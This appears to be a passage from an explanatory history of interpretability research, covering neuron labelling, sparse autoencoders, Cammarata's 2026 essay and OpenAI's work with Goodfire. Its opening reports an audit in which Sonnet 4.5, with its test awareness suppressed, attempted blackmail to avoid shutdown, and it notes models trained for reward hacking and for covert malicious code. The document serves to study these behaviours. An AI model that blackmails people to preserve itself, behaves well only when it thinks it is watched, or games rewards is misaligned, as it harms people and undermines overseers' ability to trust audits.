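Researchers tested Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Without intervention, Sonnet never attempted blackmail in 180 trials, and in 71% of them it described the situation as a test in its reasoning. After the researchers removed the lens directions for words such as "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation", it called the situation a test in 3% of trials and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7%. In the other 167 it declined, usually on ethical grounds. A model may therefore pass an audit partly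 because it represents the audit as a test, and testers who read only its answers could miss this.

The researchers also examined two models deliberately trained to misbehave, much as in the auditing game that the Clarity team played at OpenAI. The lens gave "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to get high scores from a flawed scoring system, and "secretly" and "trick" for one trained to write malicious code.

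Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all bad behaviour would show up this way. Their results suggest that practised tasks can bypass the J-space, and a sufficiently practised deception might do so too. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and words like "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. When developers train what the lens displays, even indirectly, auditors have less reason to be reassured by it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raised this risk in 2018.

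Amodei published his essay on interpretability in April 2025, a month after the circuit-tracing papers. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes his remark that people are right to be alarmed when they learn that developers do not understand their own systems. Work since then has produced striking examples of detection, but judging whether it meets his 2027 target of reliably detecting most problems requires knowing how often auditors catch real flaws and how often they raise false alarms. Estimating those rates would take many models with hidden flaws that the auditors do not know in advance, as well as models without flaws.

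## Former colleagues disagree, 2023–2026

Anthropic turned to sparse autoencoders because its researchers could not interpret the neurons of language models. Two people who had worked with Olah came to doubt that choice. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 paper on transformers, ran a team at Google DeepMind that found the autoencoders' features less useful than much simpler tools. Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, concluded that most neurons can be interpreted after all.

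### Labelling neurons with GPT-4

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling that the Clarity team had done by hand. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019.

1. GPT-4 receives texts that activate a neuron strongly, with the activation on every token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
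2. In a separate run, GPT-4 receives only the explanation and some texts, and guesses the activation on every token.
3. A program computes the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and a score of 0 means that the guesses are useless.

The test is demanding. In an invented example, a neuron's activation is 10 on "Titanic", 2 on "voyage", and 0 on "Lusitania" and "the". GPT-4 explains the neuron as "names of famous ships", so the guessed activations for those four words are 10, 0, 10 and 0, and the correlation is 0.49. Most people would say this neuron has one clear meaning, but the explanation scores badly because it is a little too broad.

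Explanations scored above 0.7 for 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or about 5,200. At 0.7, the activations guessed from an explanation account for roughly half of the variation in the real ones. Cammarata later called this "our most generous measure", because it mixed random texts with the texts that activate each neuron most. On random texts alone, only 0.2% of neurons had explanations that scored above 0.7.

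Human contractors' explanations also scored poorly, so GPT-4's writing was not the only problem. The neurons might have responded to unrelated things, or one sentence might rarely be enough to predict when a neuron fires and how strongly. The first explanation prevailed, and IBTimes UK reported that the result strengthened the belief that models represent unrelated ideas in the same neuron. Five months later, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave the median neuron of their one-layer model a score of zero. Cammarata has said he came away from this period "pessimistic" about the field, according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026).

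### Google DeepMind tests the learned features

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind at first followed Anthropic's approach, and in 2024 released more than 400 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Google's open Gemma 2 models. The team then tested whether the SAEs' features helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in what users type. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reported the outcome in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*.

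The competitor was a linear probe, about the simplest classifier there is:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the model's activation vector, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The rival classifier had the same form but could use only k of the autoencoder's features, with activations fᵢ:

p = σ(v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + v_k f_k + b)

The team had reason to hope that a few of the autoencoder's features for harm would work better than an ordinary probe on new kinds of prompt. An ordinary probe can use anything in the activations, including coincidences in its training examples. The autoencoder's features should have carried over better if they matched the concepts the model really uses.

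Probes built on sparse autoencoder features generalized worse than ordinary probes, which were nearly perfect even on prompts unlike their training examples. A single feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features could, and they also did well on similar prompts, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed about half of the gap with ordinary probes. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the activations themselves, so the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information. The team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

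This was one task, and it suits probes because examples of harmful prompts are easy to collect. An auditor who does not know what to look for has no examples to train a probe on. But other groups also found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods. *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared ways of detecting concepts and steering a model's output, and simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at both. On a podcast, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, staff at Goodfire, the start-up Cammarata later joined, said that classifiers trained on raw activations sometimes did better than classifiers trained on features at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent or personal data.

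Nanda also helped weaken the idea that the features were a model's basic units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann, Nanda and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions that the first had learned. A feature for Einstein broke down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the mood of 2024 and 2025 as confused and miserable. Different teams had mapped the same model and got different results.

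In December 2025 Nanda and his colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up complete reverse engineering as their main goal. They proposed to start from a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable proxy task for it, and try the simplest method first, using more elaborate methods only if they worked better. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should keep trying to understand networks fully.

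The disagreement left interpretability researchers on the defensive. Christopher Potts of Stanford, a co-author of *AxBench*, was among those who still thought the work worthwhile. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), written for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organized, he described "an awkward time" in which success stories were multiplying while outsiders' responses ranged from scepticism to dismissal.

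### What Anthropic did

Anthropic continued to use learned features, and the attribution graphs it published in March 2025, the same month as DeepMind's negative results, depend on them throughout. Bricken and colleagues had argued that researchers should break a network into parts that are easier to understand than the whole, and that neurons were not such parts. Anthropic's case for features had never rested on their being the best classifiers.

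Olah had admitted before DeepMind's tests that the method might miss a great deal. According to Hyperdimensional, he wrote that much of a neural network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter". By 2026 Anthropic's main papers relied on averaged activations and gradients, which need no dictionary. Its researchers did not go back to reading single neurons, but other people did.

### Circuits made of plain neurons

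If unrelated features share neurons, a circuit should need many neurons to do what a few learned features can do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this for MLP neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Two of the four authors, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, founded Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab. The paper first appeared online in January and was accepted at ICML, a machine learning conference.

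Their method uses gradients to estimate each neuron's influence on an answer, refining the attribution formula that the Google group used in 2018. They then keep the most influential neurons and check how much of the behaviour those neurons control. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 MLP neurons were enough. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, they found small sets of neurons that mapped the city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. They concluded that circuits built from neurons are as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders.

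This removes a practical argument for learned features. A transcoder takes a lot of compute to train, and its errors leave gaps in an attribution graph. Neurons are part of the model itself, so a graph of neurons has no such gaps.

But a circuit can be small without being readable, and Cammarata's stronger claim was about readability. Each of the 100 neurons might still respond to several unrelated things in other contexts, so an auditor would learn little about what a neuron does in general from its part in one grammar test.

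### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding examples. He called the piece an informal essay and a working hypothesis.

Cammarata describes superposition as the claim that networks learn not only by grouping similar things but also, when they have too few neurons, by storing unrelated things together. If so, researchers can learn almost nothing from what is grouped together, and they have to untangle the network with a second network before studying it. He now thinks that networks always, or nearly always, group only similar things, in which case researchers could study them directly.

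#### The cat-and-car neuron

His best-known example is 4e:55, the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He had looked at its grid of images hundreds of times before he asked what single thing they might have in common and saw a V shape. IBTimes UK reported that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

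The new reading is better than a mere label because it predicts responses to things that are neither cats nor cars. It also explains a wider pattern in InceptionV1, where Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by dogs, cars and other objects.

The V-shape explanation of 4e:55 fits some of the old evidence less well. The Clarity team had reported that the neuron also responds to cats' legs, which are not obviously V-shaped, and that its feature visualizations contained whiskers, fur and shiny car fronts. If the neuron detects only a shape, those details should not matter. The strictest test would be to show it drawn shapes, as Cammarata himself did with curve detectors in 2020.

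#### The car among the dogs

The example that introduced superposition in 2020 was a circuit in which a car detector feeds several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Cammarata says that he and Olah found it in 2019, that it was the only example they showed, and that he never saw another.

They had assumed that the network stored the car feature across the dog neurons for a later neuron to read back. Cammarata now says that nothing in InceptionV1 reads the combination, and that the dog neurons respond to cars for ordinary reasons rather than to store the feature. He also knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

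This seriously weakens the evidence for superposition, since *Zoom In* offered the circuit as its main reason for believing in it. It is less convincing as a disproof, because it is hard to show that nothing in the network uses a combination of neurons when that use might be spread across many weak connections. The toy models of 2022 also still show that superposition can happen, though not that it happens in InceptionV1.

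#### InceptionV1, retrained

The Clarity team had found almost no readable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames the network's design, which he says made the later layers overflow, and says weak tools made them look even worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding design changes that researchers had since invented to help deep layers learn. He judged 99–100% of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer easy to interpret.

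Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, where the two explanations make different predictions. If a network packs unrelated features together when it is short of neurons, the small versions should have more mixed neurons. He reports that they had coarser ones instead. A small version might have a single neuron for all kinds of cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular cars.

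This is his most convincing argument, because the result could have contradicted him. But he judged the neurons himself, and image classification is an easy case. InceptionV1's last layer has 1,024 channels and the network has only 1,000 categories to tell apart, so it has enough neurons for one per category. A language model has no such short list of things to represent.

A better design that removes mixed neurons doesn't show why the old design had them. To find out, Cammarata retrained the original design, which still produced messy layers, and followed the least readable neurons he could find as they developed. He says they came to respond to similar things, in ways that made sense, and did not pick up unrelated ones.

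#### How a neuron grows

He calls this process recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to respond to new triggers that grow out of its earlier ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It later also detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In the finished neuron, "iy" and "do it yourself" look like unrelated triggers, but the way it developed explains both. The idea first appeared in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons*, the 2021 paper on CLIP, and attracted little attention.

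Another neuron, in a recent large model, fired mostly on "pr" but also on strings of encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. He then decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them, and when he translated the Bengali, it fitted the pattern too.

He concludes that to call a neuron polysemantic is often to say something about the observer, who has not yet found the explanation. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the essay and the reactions to it, lists the causes that Cammarata allows for:

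- poor tools
- poor explanations based on those tools
- a network that learned badly
- recursive generalization
- superposition

The danger is that a patient observer can connect almost any two things through enough small steps. One way to check is to train the same network several times from different random starting points. The same groupings should keep appearing if neurons group things because they are similar, but should change from run to run if the network packs unrelated things wherever they fit.

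#### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2–4%.

The word "poles" matters. In many recent models, an MLP neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the residual stream x:

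a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU is another smoothed relative of ReLU, and g and u are the neuron's two lists of weights. If g · x is 3, SiLU gives about 2.86, which is multiplied by u · x. The activation is then about 5.7 if u · x is 2 and about −5.7 if u · x is −2. The activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign may mean something different. Cammarata counts the signs separately, so a neuron with two unrelated meanings, one for each sign, would count as two clean poles.

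### Why 90% and 1.7% do not compare

The essay mentions both figures, and many readers saw a leap from one to the other. The studies measured different things.

| Study | Model | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, all neurons | An explanation predicts activations with a correlation above 0.7 | 1.7% of neurons |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer model with 512 neurons | One person scores samples without knowing their source | Median score 0 out of 14 |
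| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | A neuron pole has one main job | About 90% of poles |
| Cammarata, 2026, in Hindustan Times | GPT-2 XL, 500 random neurons | A neuron has one main meaning | About 70% of neurons |

The hypothetical Titanic neuron would fail the first test and pass the last two. Having one main job is a looser standard than being predictable token by token. The models also differ in size, age and design, and the 2026 audits used much stronger AI tools than GPT-4. If each of a neuron's two poles were clean 90% of the time, independently of the other, only 81% of neurons would be clean at both poles.

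The GPT-2 XL figure is the closest to a fair comparison because the network is the same. Chance could move it by about four points either way with 500 neurons, but it would still be far above 1.7%. Cammarata changed both the tools and the standard between the two studies, though, and the figures don't show how much each change contributed. Someone could settle this by writing new explanations with today's tools and scoring them by the 2023 method.

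Cammarata makes part of this case himself. In a footnote he explains that the share depends on how many weak activations an auditor includes and on what counts as one thing. His Titanic neuron, for example, activates weakly on stories about voyages in general and steam engines of the period. He would have preferred to give no single number, but early readers felt lost without one. When he counted only strong activations in the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, though he calls these samples small.

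### The replies

Some of the loudest praise came from OpenAI. Dean Ball, who works there, thought the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning, and an anonymous colleague who posts as roon called it a possible "major moment in scientific history". Interpretability researchers were calmer. Mowshowitz quoted an observer who was puzzled that Leo Gao and others in the field thought the essay was merely fine. Mowshowitz agreed that it was good work, but he thought people had exaggerated it and pointed out that the 1.7% and 90% figures were not directly comparable.

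According to IBTimes UK, Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought that Cammarata defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of his examples still looked polysemantic. Even with a strict definition, he added, researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee that they have seen all of it. Hindustan Times carried this objection as a joke that a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks.

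This objection concerns the purpose of the work, because a safety auditor needs to know what a network will do in rare situations, and a list of clear labels does not show that if the meaning is in the combinations. Cammarata answers that understanding compounds, since each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing. He therefore thinks the whole network may be easier to understand than one chosen part of it, such as whatever produces deception. He calls the last step of this argument, that studying neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

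Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, was even more sceptical. Neither Olah nor Anthropic seems to have published a detailed response, although the essay rejects an interpretation that Olah helped to write and the hypothesis behind years of Anthropic's work.

*DUNE* (2026) describes three neurons in a small Gemma model that each respond to several kinds of text. One fires on web styling code and conversational prose, and another on passages about chemistry, biology and software. These may be neurons that Cammarata would explain with more effort, or real mixtures in a model with too few neurons. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) offers a theory in which both are possible. If the things a network represents are rare and distinct, and activations cannot be negative, the best arrangement gives each thing its own neuron. If there are too few neurons, it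 spreads things across them in a way that a sparse autoencoder can undo. On this theory, Cammarata could be right about large models while Anthropic was right about its 512-neuron model.

Anthropic had already shown, using models with one active neuron per layer, that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways this can happen. For example, a layer with two neurons might store two features as (1, 1) and (1, −1). The layer has room for both directions at right angles, so the features are not in superposition, but both neurons respond to both features. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes that dictionary learning can find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so Anthropic's success with sparse autoencoders did not prove the superposition hypothesis.

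Conversely, finding neurons with one clear meaning each would not rule out superposition elsewhere in a transformer. All the MLP neurons write to the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, so their output directions must overlap, whatever each neuron represents.

### The companion paper

Sceptics had asked for data, and on 10 November Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published some in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. All five authors are at Goodfire, and Cammarata is listed last. Curt Tigges had also co-written the 2025 paper with Nanda on why sparse autoencoders do not find basic units.

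They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many alternative sets of MLP neurons. They started from three ways neurons could have been hopeless to interpret. A neuron might have no identifiable role of its own, it might fire strongly on too many different things for a short description, or no description might be precise enough to predict its activity.

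For the first, they set the weakest 92.2% of these activations to zero each time the model ran. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that neurons affect the model's output mostly when they fire strongly. This supports Cammarata's decision to judge neurons by their strong activations. Some weak activations still matter, however. The paper describes restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, the small positive outputs that result when both of a neuron's two numbers are negative.

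For the second, they traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the cases that work alike into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This is a better definition of "one job" than a person's impression of the texts, because it depends on what the network does with the neuron.

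For the third, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions. Other models then had to use the descriptions:

- A judge model could tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage, as opposed to a random one, with 95% accuracy.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token from the description. Putting the simulated values in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired after deleting the neuron.
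- Models wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second test is the most informative. It resembles the 2023 method but measures success better, and it comes closer than most work on language models to the standard Gabriel Goh set in 2019, that an explanation should be able to replace the part it explains. However, it covers only strong activations, and more than a quarter of the repairable damage remained. The first test is fairly easy because passages chosen to excite a neuron differ from random text in obvious ways.

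Tigges and colleagues were more cautious than the essay, writing that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic" rather than claiming that every neuron means one thing. Their model has tens of billions of parameters, and Cammarata's essay reports similar findings in Kimi K3, which has trillions. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), published by other researchers the same month, cites Cammarata as motivation for studying neurons directly and the companion paper as evidence.

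### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

Goodfire had a commercial interest in all this, because it sells tools for looking inside models. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. A companion article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

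A senior OpenAI manager proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, or working with it in some other way, but the two sides did not agree on a purchase. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*. Anthropic was also a Goodfire shareholder. It had invested $1 million in 2025, its first direct investment in another start-up.

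OpenAI and Goodfire did agree to work together. On 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside organizations that would examine its models from within the company. Another was Transluce, whose founders had helped show that circuits are sparse in neurons. Goodfire's researchers will use their own tools to watch models during training and look for unintended behaviour. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reported.

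In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the access was very narrow and none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time.
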